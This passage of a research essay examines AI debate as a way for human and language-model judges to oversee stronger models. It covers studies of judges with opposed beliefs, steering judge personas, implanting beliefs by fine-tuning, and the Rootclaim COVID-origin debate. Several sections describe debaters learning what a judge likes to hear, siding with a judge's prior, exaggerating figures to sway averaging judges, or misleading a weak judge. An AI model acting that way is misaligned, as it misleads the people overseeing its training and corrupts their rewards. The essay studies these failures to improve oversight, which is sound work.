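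Judges switched from wrong answers to right ones about as often in consultancy as in debate. Debate's advantage came from fewer judges abandoning right answers, presumably because an opponent could challenge a misleading argument.

Debate also improved the judges' calibration, which Rahman and colleagues measured with the Brier score. The score is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. The average score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

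Differences between the judges weaken the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the team then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their starting accuracy was only slightly higher than that of the consultancy judges (63.2% against 61.4%), but careful people may benefit more from any exchange of arguments.

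### Opposed beliefs with almost equal accuracy

Before the debates, mainstream judges assessed 64.2% of the COVID-19 claims correctly, and sceptical judges 62.0%. Their disagreement about the pandemic made almost no difference to their accuracy on these claims.

This makes some sense because several of the claims have little to do with what the two groups disagree about. One concerns how long droplets from talking stay in the air, and another whether men or women have more antibodies after exposure. On other claims, a mainstream view could even make a person less accurate. Homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones, and a person who doubts all masks may accept this more readily than a person who trusts them. Rahman and colleagues use the same claim to illustrate how someone with a correct general belief can still misjudge a specific statement.

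The study is a weak test of whether debate can overcome divergence because there was almost no gap in accuracy for debate to close. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalise the performance of the two groups while consultancy favours sceptics. They estimate an odds ratio of 1.55 for this effect, but the 95% confidence interval (0.87 to 2.74) includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the data do not establish that the effect exists.

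### False assumptions about technology

Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that a judge's general belief would affect the answer. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including exascale computers, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. For each, they wrote a true general statement and a false one, for example that scientists have taken a picture of a black hole and that they have not. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements per topic. In each pair, the correct statement fits the true general statement and the incorrect one fits the false general statement.

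Participants first chose between the general statements, which sorted them into two roughly equal groups. They then chose between two specific statements and gave their confidence. In the debate conditions, each person read one finished debate, in which two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 each made three speeches of up to 100 words. The debaters did not know what the judge believed. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some others at random to balance the groups. This left 507 participants in five conditions. In three conditions, with 261 participants in total, each participant judged alone. In the other two, participants discussed the debate with other people or with language models.

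One debate was about American policy in the 1970s on supersonic passenger flights. The first debater argued that a ban had restricted an existing market, and cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The second argued that the government had funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. That reply is good if the judge believes that no one has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This auxiliary belief about the technology determines which account of the policy makes sense to her.

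The researchers required debaters to argue in line with the general belief behind their answer, so a debate about policy was also a debate about whether the aircraft existed. Benoît and Dubra recommend this kind of argument for resolving disagreements. A quick search would have shown whether the aircraft existed, but the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

These are the results for each group of judges:

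| | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 21.9% | 18.8% |
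| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

The overall rise with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the rise within each group was not. Consultancy changed many answers, about as many for the worse as for the better.

Debate narrowed the gap in accuracy between the two groups from 42 percentage points to 26. The true effect is probably smaller, because only 20% of the 45 judges with a false general belief were right before the debate, compared with 30% to 38% of similar judges in the other conditions. If chance explains part of that difference, their second answers would probably have been better even without a debate.

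The two discussion conditions provide a check, because the 232 people in them also read a debate and answered alone before any discussion. Combining them with the 92 single judges gives these totals:

| | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True general belief | 181 | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| False general belief | 143 | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| All | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The overall gain is now about 10 points instead of 16, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 37 points to 26.

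In the combined figures, debate corrected similar shares of the judges who began with the wrong answer, 33% of those with a false general belief and 38% of those with a true one. The group with the false belief gained more overall because more of its members were wrong to begin with. Its members were also more likely to give up a right answer, because a debater can more easily talk judges out of one that conflicts with their other beliefs. Of the 40 who started out right, 11 abandoned their answer after the debate (28%), compared with 14 of 117 in the other group (12%).

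After the debate, judges with a false general belief were still wrong 56% of the time. A developer who recruited only such judges would reward the wrong answer more often than the right one, even though debate had made the judges considerably more accurate.

These beliefs were also fairly weak. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly so that beliefs would be weak, and the 92 single judges reported an average confidence of only 58 out of 100 before the debate. Across the human experiments, people's specific answers matched their general beliefs 67% of the time. Rahman and colleagues recruited people with firm views, but those views hardly affected the judges' accuracy. A harder test would use firm beliefs that lead judges to opposite answers.

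### A second question on the same topic

If a debate corrects a judge's underlying belief, she should also do better on related questions that the debaters never discussed. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people. For example, someone who had read the debate about American policy on supersonic flight might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who now accepts that supersonic airliners existed has a reason to choose the commercial flight.

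Accuracy rose from 50.6% on the first question to 58.4% on the second. It rose from 31.3% to 47.9% among judges with a false general belief and fell from 73.2% to 70.7% among those with a true one. The researchers conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, because final accuracy was almost the same as when judges answered a question about the debate itself.

The evidence for this is thin. The 95% confidence interval for final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The interval for the difference between the two debate conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. The questions before and after the debate also differed, so some of the change could come from a difference in difficulty. But we would expect this pattern if some judges had changed an auxiliary belief, since only the group with the false belief had one to correct.

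### What a judge's confidence reveals

In both studies, judges who were less sure beforehand benefited more from debate, as Bayesian judges would. Among the COVID-19 judges who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those whose confidence was 40 or lower, half of those between 40 and 70, and 33% of those above 70. Carro and colleagues found that less confident judges gained about 4 percentage points more than confident ones, though this difference was not statistically significant.

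Verdicts given with high confidence after the debate were more likely to be correct. In one pool of judges from the study by Carro and colleagues, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts. A developer could therefore train on confident verdicts and discard the rest, but it would pay for many debates that it doesn't use.

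A confidence threshold would do little to correct for a judge's background beliefs. Among the 92 single judges, those with a false general belief were right much less often than those with a true one, but their average confidence after the debate was slightly higher, at 69.6 against 66.2. In the larger pool of 216 judges used to study voting, judges with a false belief were slightly less confident, at 65.8 against 69.3. Because the groups' averages differed by less than 4 points in both cases, a threshold would keep many wrong verdicts from judges with false beliefs.

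Carro and colleagues found that judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy, more than after a debate, while their accuracy fell slightly.

### Equal accuracy with different agreement

Both teams report their main results as average accuracy. This is the right figure for asking whether debate helps judges find the truth, but it does not show whether the verdict depends on who the judge is. Suppose Ruth and Omar each read the same 100 transcripts and each give the correct answer 70 times, about the accuracy of both groups after the COVID-19 debates. These are the two extreme possibilities:

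| | Judges make the same mistakes | Judges never make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 40 |
| Only Ruth right | 0 | 30 |
| Only Omar right | 0 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Agreement | 100% | 40% |

An experimenter who reported only accuracy would publish the same number for both cases. But in the first case, either judge would reach the same verdict on any debate, while in the second, replacing one judge with the other would reverse the verdict on 60 transcripts.

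The two cases would also affect training differently. If Ruth and Omar make the same mistakes, training consistently rewards debaters for defending the wrong answer on 30 questions. If they make different mistakes and each judges half the debates, right and wrong answers win equally often on 60 questions, and the right answer wins on the other 40. A developer therefore needs to know how often the judges agree on the right answer and how often on the wrong one, because agreement is not valuable in itself.

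A difference in accuracy does guarantee some disagreement. If two judges are right with frequencies a and b on the same set of two-answer questions, the share of questions on which they agree must lie within these limits:

|a + b − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

For the 324 judges in the combined figures, this means that a judge with a true general belief and one with a false one would have agreed 7% to 63% of the time before the debate and 14% to 74% afterwards, if both groups read the same mix of debates. Agreement may therefore have risen or fallen, but at least a quarter of such pairs would still have given opposite verdicts after the debate.

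Researchers could measure divergence by how often judges with opposed beliefs agree before and after reading the same transcript. They would need to compare this rate with the rate for pairs of judges who share a belief, because people also disagree through carelessness or chance. If opposed pairs agree on 58% of transcripts, their different beliefs explain very little of the disagreement when like-minded pairs agree on 60%, but much more when like-minded pairs agree on 85%.

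### Whether the existing data contain the answer

We can't calculate this figure from the human sessions that Rahman and colleagues ran, because judges questioned the debaters during the debate, so each session produced its own transcript. The 448 debates covered at most 121 claims, so several judges often heard the same claim, and a researcher could count how often opposed judges agreed about it. But if a sceptic and a believer gave different answers, that might be because the sceptic had asked a better question and received more evidence.

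The data from Carro and colleagues are more promising, because the debates were complete before anyone read them. The 92 single judges would provide few opposed pairs, since they were spread over 100 specific questions. But for their analysis of voting, the researchers combined judges from three conditions into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. These groups contain 110 judges with a true general belief and 106 with a false one. If the two kinds were mixed at random, about 54 groups would include both, and each of those would contain two opposed pairs.

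That would make about 108 opposed pairs, enough to estimate agreement to within roughly 10 percentage points. This would be precise enough to detect a large effect of debate on agreement, but not a rise of 5 points. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could do the calculation.

Even this would not show whether the judges who disagreed were reasoning well. That would require at least each judge's probability before and after the debate. Both teams instead asked judges to rate their confidence in their chosen answer from 0 to 100. Carro and colleagues told participants that 0 meant "not at all confident", so a participant might give a 40 to an answer she considers more likely than not. If the rating were a probability, a 40 would mean she considered the other answer more likely.

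Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by asking judges to divide 100% between the two answers. A new experiment could ask the same of judges whose firm beliefs about a subject favor opposite answers, with several judges from each side reading each finished transcript. Some pairs of opposed judges would shift their log-odds by similar amounts in the same direction and still give opposite verdicts, as Ruth and Omar did. Other pairs would shift in opposite directions, and the researcher could then ask those judges which sources they trusted.

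## AI debates judged by language models given opposed beliefs

A researcher can have a language model judge the same finished debate twice, first with a true belief about the topic in its instructions and then with a false one. Nothing else changes, so any systematic difference between the verdicts comes from the belief. Human judges can't provide as clean a comparison because people with opposed beliefs differ in many other ways.

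Carro and colleagues ran the main experiments of this kind, using the same debates about little-known technologies that they showed to people. They had to put the false beliefs in the models' instructions because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. With no belief in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right statement 85% of the time before reading a debate.

### Ways to give a model a belief

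The simplest way to give a judge a belief is through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any other text. Carro and colleagues told each model that it was a judge with a particular prior belief and should respond "authentically from this perspective". After the debate, they told it to ignore its general knowledge and rely only on that belief and the debaters' arguments, but said it could revise the belief if the debate gave it strong enough reasons.

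A second method adds a persona, such as the judge's religion, gender and political affiliation. A third changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. To find out which activations go with a persona, the researchers had three small open models answer 50 science questions in the role of, for example, an astronomer or someone afraid of flying. The average difference from the activations behind the model's ordinary answers gives a direction, v. While the model judges a debate, the researchers adjust its activations, h, at eight layers:

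h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations point in the persona's direction. If it is below the threshold τ, the adjustment raises it to τ. Otherwise the activations stay as they are.

To check these methods, Carro and colleagues measured how often the answers judges gave to specific questions before the debate matched their assigned beliefs. The small models' answers matched 58% of the time with adjusted activations alone, 76% with the system prompt alone and 79% with all three methods together. Five larger commercial models, given only the system prompt, gave matching answers between 85% and 97% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

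A high figure doesn't show that the model has acquired a belief, because a model playing a part would also give answers that fit the belief. For example, a model can answer as someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed and still describe Concorde when asked normally. Adjusting activations doesn't solve this problem, because the direction v comes from answers the model gave while playing a part. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may see a conflict between staying in a perspective and revising it, so some of the results may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

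### Five models and the same transcripts

The table shows how often each commercial model was correct before and after the debates. Because both versions of each model read the same 198 transcripts, their accuracies limit how often they could have agreed, and the last column follows from those limits.

| Judge | True belief | False belief | No belief | Opposite verdicts after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
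| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% to 93.4% | 13.1% to 8.1% | 85.3% to 78.9% | 85–98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% to 99.5% | 16.7% to 5.6% | 84.8% to 90.4% | 94–95% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% to 94.9% | 17.7% to 26.8% | 86.4% to 84.8% | 68–78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% to 100% | 6.1% to 7.6% | 92.9% to 96.0% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% to 100% | 3.5% to 20.2% | 91.8% to 91.3% | 80% |

The shifts that moved Claude Sonnet 4's two groups apart were only 4 and 10 judgements out of 198, and neither is statistically significant (p = 0.50 and p = 0.13). The evidence of groups moving apart is stronger for GPT-5.2, where the shifts were 13 and 11 points (p < 0.001 for both). Claude's shifts were larger and significant when the question after the debate concerned a different aspect of the same topic, though a difference in difficulty between the two questions could explain some of that.

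Debate does not always push LLM judges with opposed beliefs apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest exception. Debate raised the accuracy of its judges with false beliefs from 3.5% to 20.2%, and that of GPT-4o's by 9 percentage points. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with false beliefs still gave the wrong verdict in about 80% of debates, so a developer using such a judge would mostly reward wrong answers.

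Among judges with no assigned belief, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2. Claude's accuracy fell by 6 points (p = 0.068), and that of the three small open models fell by between 10 and 25. Much of the small models' loss came from sensitivity to argument order. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42% when it came second. This is a reasoning error, and it could lead two copies of the same model with the same belief to opposite verdicts if they read the arguments in different orders.

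Consultancy narrowed the accuracy gap between Claude judges given a true belief and those given a false one from 81 points to 54. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one. Carro and colleagues think the judges deferred to the only adviser they heard, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. A protocol can therefore reduce disagreement between judges without making them more accurate overall.

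### Belief revision or better role-play

We can examine the judges' behavior more closely by totaling the individual answer changes across the five commercial models. Before the debate, most answers fit the assigned belief, but some already conflicted with it.

| Answer before the debate | Judges with a true belief who changed it | Judges with a false belief who changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted with the assigned belief | 60 of 72 (83%) | 91 of 113 (81%) |
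| Fitted the assigned belief | 12 of 918 (1%) | 113 of 877 (13%) |

Judges dropped about four in five of the answers that conflicted with their assigned belief, whether those answers were right or wrong. The debates seem to have shown them which answer fit the belief. For example, one question asks whether the scientist Jacob Hanna studies synthetic embryo models or genetic disorders. A judge told to believe that nobody works on synthetic embryos might still choose synthetic embryo models, the correct answer, at first. The debaters then have to argue from opposite general claims about synthetic embryos, which makes the conflict obvious, and the judge switches.

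A human judge who was certain of the false claim could reasonably do the same. She would have learned what her belief implies, but nothing that counts against it. The human participants in this study were much less certain, and those with a false general belief gave up only 28% of their right answers after a debate. The LLM judges may therefore imitate dogmatic people fairly well but people with moderate priors poorly.

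The correct answer had some advantage. Judges changed 13% of the wrong answers that fitted a false belief, but only 1% of the right answers that fitted a true one. The correct side may have had better arguments, or an argument about Concorde may have prompted the model to drop its role and answer as it would without one. Both explanations fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement, since that model was right 92% of the time with no assigned belief.

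The judges' confidence doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because it fell after the debates for every model in both groups, even where accuracy rose. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given a true belief, reached 100% accuracy while its average confidence dropped from 98 to 94.

A better test would vary the judge's role. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses online posts whose authors recorded whether a reply had changed their view. In one condition, a model plays the author and reports whether the reply changed its view. In the other, it predicts as an outsider whether the author's view changed. A researcher could ask a model to predict how a person with a false belief would judge a debate. If its predictions matched the verdicts it gave when assigned that belief, those verdicts might only be predictions about a character. The researcher could also delete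 the belief from the instructions after the debate and ask for the verdict again. If the model immediately returned to its usual answer, it was probably role-playing.

### Personas that made judges more accurate

Rahman and colleagues got much better results from LLM judges on their COVID-19 claims. They gave GPT-4o personas that matched the people in their human study, including their age, education, political views and beliefs about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. These judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, and the human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

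The debaters' knowledge of the judge's persona made almost no difference. Distinguishing a gap of 1.2 points from chance would take about 9,000 debates in each condition, if the judgements were independent. The small difference is mildly reassuring, given the theoretical worry that debaters will tailor false arguments to a judge's beliefs. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, so the experiment doesn't show what debaters would do after many rounds of practice in front of the same judge.

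Judges with assigned beliefs did much better here than in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, and the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o took part in both, and its average accuracy across true and false beliefs was 61% after the technology debates, compared with 77% to 79% on COVID-19.

The most important difference is probably how closely the beliefs were tied to the answers. Each wrong statement about technology fitted the false belief, but sceptical views on COVID-19 barely affected people's accuracy. A model that imitated a sceptic perfectly would therefore have been about as accurate as one that imitated a believer.

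The two studies also differed in what information the judges could use. Carro and colleagues told their judges to ignore general knowledge, and suggest that the results may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides a model's existing knowledge. Debaters in the COVID-19 study could cite web pages, so their debates may have given judges more new information.

The combined accuracy of 78.5% also doesn't show whether mainstream and sceptical personas differed. It would be the same if they scored 88% and 69% respectively, or if both scored 78.5%. To tell whether debate narrowed or widened any gap, we would need each group's accuracy before and after the debates.

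None of this explains why personas raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 points, even though half of them included beliefs that most experts reject. After debates, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the corresponding human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one, so the personas did not make it better at imitating the people they described. For sceptics, agreement fell from 70.4% to 64.8%. Perhaps having a persona made the model read the debates differently, whatever beliefs the persona included. Running the same personas on the technology questions, with and without the ban on general knowledge, would help to test this.

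### Beliefs that come from training

LLM judges also acquire beliefs in training that no one chose for judging debates. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of claims and arguments from 1 to 7. In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither contains an argument. Telling the models to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed did not remove the bias when claims involved harmful topics or misinformation.

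In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the model noted in its explanation that the argument lacked support but still gave it a high score because the claim was generally accepted.

A judge who has to say which claim is true should prefer the second one about bleach, but such a judge will favour one side of a debate whatever the debaters say. Zahraei and colleagues tested this with debates in which both speeches had the same structure. In debates about harmful claims, GPT-4o-mini scored the debater on the true side about 2 points higher. For OLMo-3-7B the gap was 0.4 points, but it grew to 2.9 when the researchers asked the model to explain its reasoning. If training had given the model a false belief, it would favour the debater defending the falsehood in the same way.

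To show that the ratings depend on training and not just on the truth, the researchers invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik. They trained OLMo-3-7B further on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating of the bare sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. Because Anvik is fictional, the model had no facts about him to learn, so only the documents could have caused the change.

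A researcher could train two copies of a model on opposite accounts of an unfamiliar topic and show both copies the same debates. This may be a better way to give a judge a belief than assigning it in a prompt, which tells the model to play a part. The accounts would have to concern a question with a known answer. Otherwise, the researcher could measure only whether the copies agreed, not whether they judged correctly.

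*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which a judge was misled even though it could check the facts. Two LLM judges with access to a computer system assessed whether another AI system had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert. It deferred to the expert, scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other judge scored it 0.99. A judge may reasonably trust an expert on matters it can't check, but this one had already seen the evidence that the expert was wrong.

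### Debaters who choose the judge's side

The debaters in the technology and COVID-19 experiments had to defend the answers the researchers assigned. A debater that chooses its own answer can also please the judge through that choice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral dilemmas and questions with no agreed answer, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

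The researchers first asked four models for their views on 300 questions. They asked each question five times and also reworded it, then kept the 145 questions on which all the models were consistent. Next, they described a judge who would tend to hold the opposite view and asked each model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge.

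This would matter in training because a model often chooses its own answer, as Alice does in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. If the judge leans strongly towards a wrong answer, proposing that answer may be easier than persuading the judge of the right one. An opponent could still point out the mistake, but such a judge may not accept the objection.

The judge in the 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't play the persona. Although instructed to be objective, it chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of repeated debates, whichever models were debating. Random choices would have produced about 60%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. However, some positions are easier to defend, and a judge with no prior beliefs would also consistently favour those.

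The models were more persuasive when they defended views they had previously expressed. If this holds generally, an honest debater has some advantage even where nobody knows the right answer. But when another model compared the individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. It is therefore unclear why the models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they agreed with.

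### Debate where the answers can be checked

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models, though a simpler prompt halved the gain in one of the three. The other two showed no benefit.

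Debate helped in the three cases where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two cases, neither condition held, and judges tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it. Elasky and colleagues can't say which condition matters more, since the two always occurred together.

Two of the successful judges also started with opposite leanings on the logic puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 was too ready to reject correct solutions, while Gemini 3 Flash was too ready to accept wrong ones. Debate mainly reduced the error each judge was prone to. An objection such as "this rule gives the wrong colour in the third example" gives a judge something specific to check, whatever its initial leaning.

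Kenton and colleagues, who used the judge's verdicts as a training reward, also tracked the correlation between those verdicts and the true answers. The correlation fell steadily when Alice trained alone but stayed stable for much longer when Bob criticised her solutions. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when she trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last of these. When they weakened the judge further, Alice misled it sooner, but they could compensate by letting her reply to Bob's critique.

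This is good evidence that debate can make a weak judge more useful for training on mathematics. Kenton and colleagues also hope to use debate for subjective value judgements and open-ended research, where it would be harder to tell whether training was working. Alice's reward rises both when she learns to give better answers and when she learns what the judge likes to hear. Kenton and colleagues could distinguish the two because they had the correct answers. A developer also needs correct answers to find out whether a critic classifies solutions better than the judge does.

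Legal decisions raise the same difficulty. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that decide between competing legal arguments. On easy questions, a researcher can check whether persuasion leads the model to the right answer more often. Hard questions have no agreed answer, and a model should be open to compelling arguments on them without being too easily swayed. Counting verdict changes can't show whether a judge that never changes its verdict is stubborn or correct.

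A developer could test whether a model's judge affects what it learns about a contested factual question by training two copies of the model through debate. One copy would have a judge that holds a true belief and the other a judge that holds a false belief, and the questions would have known answers that are kept out of training. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that the first judge would initially reward the right answer in about 93% of debates and the second in about 8%. Most importantly, the test could show whether practice helps the debaters persuade the second judge of the truth or only teaches them to give the answers it already prefers.

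## Long public disputes in which informed judges stayed apart

Experimental debates last only a few rounds, so opposed judges might agree more if they had more time and evidence. In some public disputes, informed people have spent days or weeks on a single question. These disputes are less controlled than experiments, but several participants published their numbers, so readers can see where they disagreed.

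### A $100,000 debate about the origin of COVID-19

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which publishes Bayesian calculations on disputed questions and offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) gave an 89% probability that researchers in Wuhan had developed the virus and released it by accident. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no public profile, took the bet and argued for zoonosis, the natural passage of the virus from an animal to people.

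Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the debate, which ran for about 15 hours over three sessions. Wilf and Miller had agreed on two judges, Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. The judges could question both sides. Each spent about 100 hours on the case and received $5,000.

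Both judges ruled for Miller. Wilf did not change his mind, and by the end of the debate Rootclaim had raised its probability of a lab leak. The lasting disagreement was therefore between the judges and the losing side.

### One item that divided the calculations

Wilf, both judges, Alexander and another viewer, Daniel Filan, all estimated prior odds and likelihood ratios for the main pieces of evidence. Alexander put their figures into a common format. Multiplying related items together gives this table, in which numbers above 1 favour a lab leak:

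| | Wilf | Stansifer (judge) | Van Treuren (judge) | Alexander | Filan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a lab leak against a natural outbreak in Wuhan, before the evidence below | 16 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| First known cases were at a market selling wildlife | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Unusual features of the furin cleavage site | 25 | 20 | 4.3 | 25 | 24 |
| Everything else | 2.7 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.45 | 2.8 |
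| Resulting probability of a lab leak | 99.8% | 0.08% | 0.35% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| The same, using Wilf's figure for the market | 99.8% | 43% | 64% | 94% | 87% |

The furin cleavage site is a part of the virus that helps it infect human airway cells. No other known virus in its immediate family has one, and Wilf's side counted it among their best evidence. The debaters argued about it at length, but four of the five people in the table gave it almost the same weight.

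They disagreed far more about the market. Wilf thought its role was almost irrelevant, while Stansifer thought that role was 2,000 times more likely after a natural outbreak than after a lab leak. If the others had used Wilf's figure for this one item, three of them would have favoured a lab leak and Stansifer would have put the odds close to even. If Wilf had used Stansifer's figure, his probability of a lab leak would have fallen to 35%.

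The first row also differs. Assuming the Wuhan Institute of Virology was working on such a virus, Stansifer and Van Treuren gave prior odds of 128 and 165 in favour of a leak, higher than Wilf's 80, so the judges did not begin with a bias against the lab-leak hypothesis. They then discounted these odds because they doubted that the institute had a suitable virus or was doing this kind of work. It makes little difference to the final odds whether those doubts are counted in the prior or the evidence.

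The judges also reached their shared verdict by different routes. The institute had published no virus close enough to serve as a starting point. Van Treuren thought this made a lab leak 100 times less likely, while Stansifer thought it only halved the odds. Stansifer was much more doubtful than Van Treuren that the institute was doing the relevant research. If a debate protocol had made the verdict depend on one of these leaf questions, the two judges might have disagreed.

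### Why the market meant different things

Miller reasoned that if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, the first known case could have been almost anyone in Wuhan. About one in 10,000 people there worked as vendors at the market, so that was roughly the chance that the first known case would be a vendor.

Alexander began with that figure and divided it by four, because the market accounted for only about a quarter of the opportunities for an animal virus to infect people in Wuhan. He then divided it by five, partly because Wilf was so confident and partly to allow for mistakes in his own model. This left a ratio of 1 to 500. Dividing by five was a rough application of Aumann's theorem, since Alexander treated Wilf's opinion as evidence.

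Wilf rejected the idea that an outbreak from a laboratory was equally likely to first appear anywhere. The market was crowded and poorly ventilated, and many of the same people returned every day. In places that had eliminated COVID-19, new clusters had repeatedly appeared in seafood markets, including one in Beijing that had no suspicious wildlife. Wilf thought there was at least a 1% chance that a leaked virus would first be noticed in a market like this. He put the chance of a natural outbreak starting there at less than 3%, because the related SARS virus had mostly reached people in restaurants and other places that handled wildlife. By these estimates, the outbreak's appearance at the market favored zoonosis by less than three to one, which is only weak evidence.

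This disagreement is about an auxiliary belief: how easily a seafood market produces the first visible cluster when the virus comes from somewhere else. Miller replied that imported frozen fish had brought the virus to the Beijing market. Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, on Astral Codex Ten, cites research that traced that outbreak to one stall selling imported salmon. Wilf answered that many other places receive frozen goods, so imports still don't explain why the clusters formed in markets. Each answer raised another question on which they disagreed, much as judge B could always find a new reason to distrust the regulator.

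### Mistakes in the reasoning

Wilf says his opponents confused the probability of the market cluster after a lab leak with the likelihood ratio, which also depends on the cluster's probability after a natural outbreak. That would be a mistake, but it explains little of the gap between their estimates. When Alexander corrected it, his ratio moved from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500, still far from Wilf's 1 in 2.

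Another complaint is about how the judges used the debaters' numbers. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, writes that his side avoided extreme probabilities to allow for its own possible errors, and that Miller did not. For example, Wilf said he could have claimed that the furin cleavage site had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving naturally, but he used one in 20. He argues that when the judges could not decide who was right, they settled on "some average of the two", which favoured Miller.

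Training debaters with a judge who takes the geometric mean of the two sides' ratios for each item would teach them to exaggerate. For the market, Miller claims 1/10,000 and Wilf claims 1/2, so the judge would use about 1/141. For the furin site, Miller claims 1 and Wilf claims 20, so the judge would use about 4.5. Together, these make a lab leak about 30 times less likely. If Wilf had claimed a million for the furin site, the combined ratio would have made a lab leak about seven times more likely.

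This probably did not decide the actual verdict. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before adding a calculation, and he questioned whether the calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren reasoned through the case both intuitively and numerically, and was relieved when the two methods gave the same answer. Alexander's first calculation contained errors and gave 99.999% for zoonosis, but he planned to ignore it and keep his estimate of about 90%. The published numbers are therefore partly attempts to express conclusions that people had reached in other ways, and the table may overstate how well one item explains the disagreement.

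Miller's published odds of more than 10²⁰ to 1 against a lab leak are even less informative. Alexander later explained that Miller had not meant them seriously. Miller was responding to odds of 700 million to 1, which Wilf had mentioned during the debate as an example of the odds one gets without allowing for human error.

### What two agreeing judges can show

The judges' agreement is evidence that Miller made the better case to informed people without firm opinions. It is weaker evidence of how committed believers would respond, because both debaters had to accept the judges. Astral Codex Ten notes that they could agree on judges only because many intelligent people had not made up their minds. In a debate about whether the Earth is flat, an undecided judge would be so unusual that nobody should trust their reasoning.

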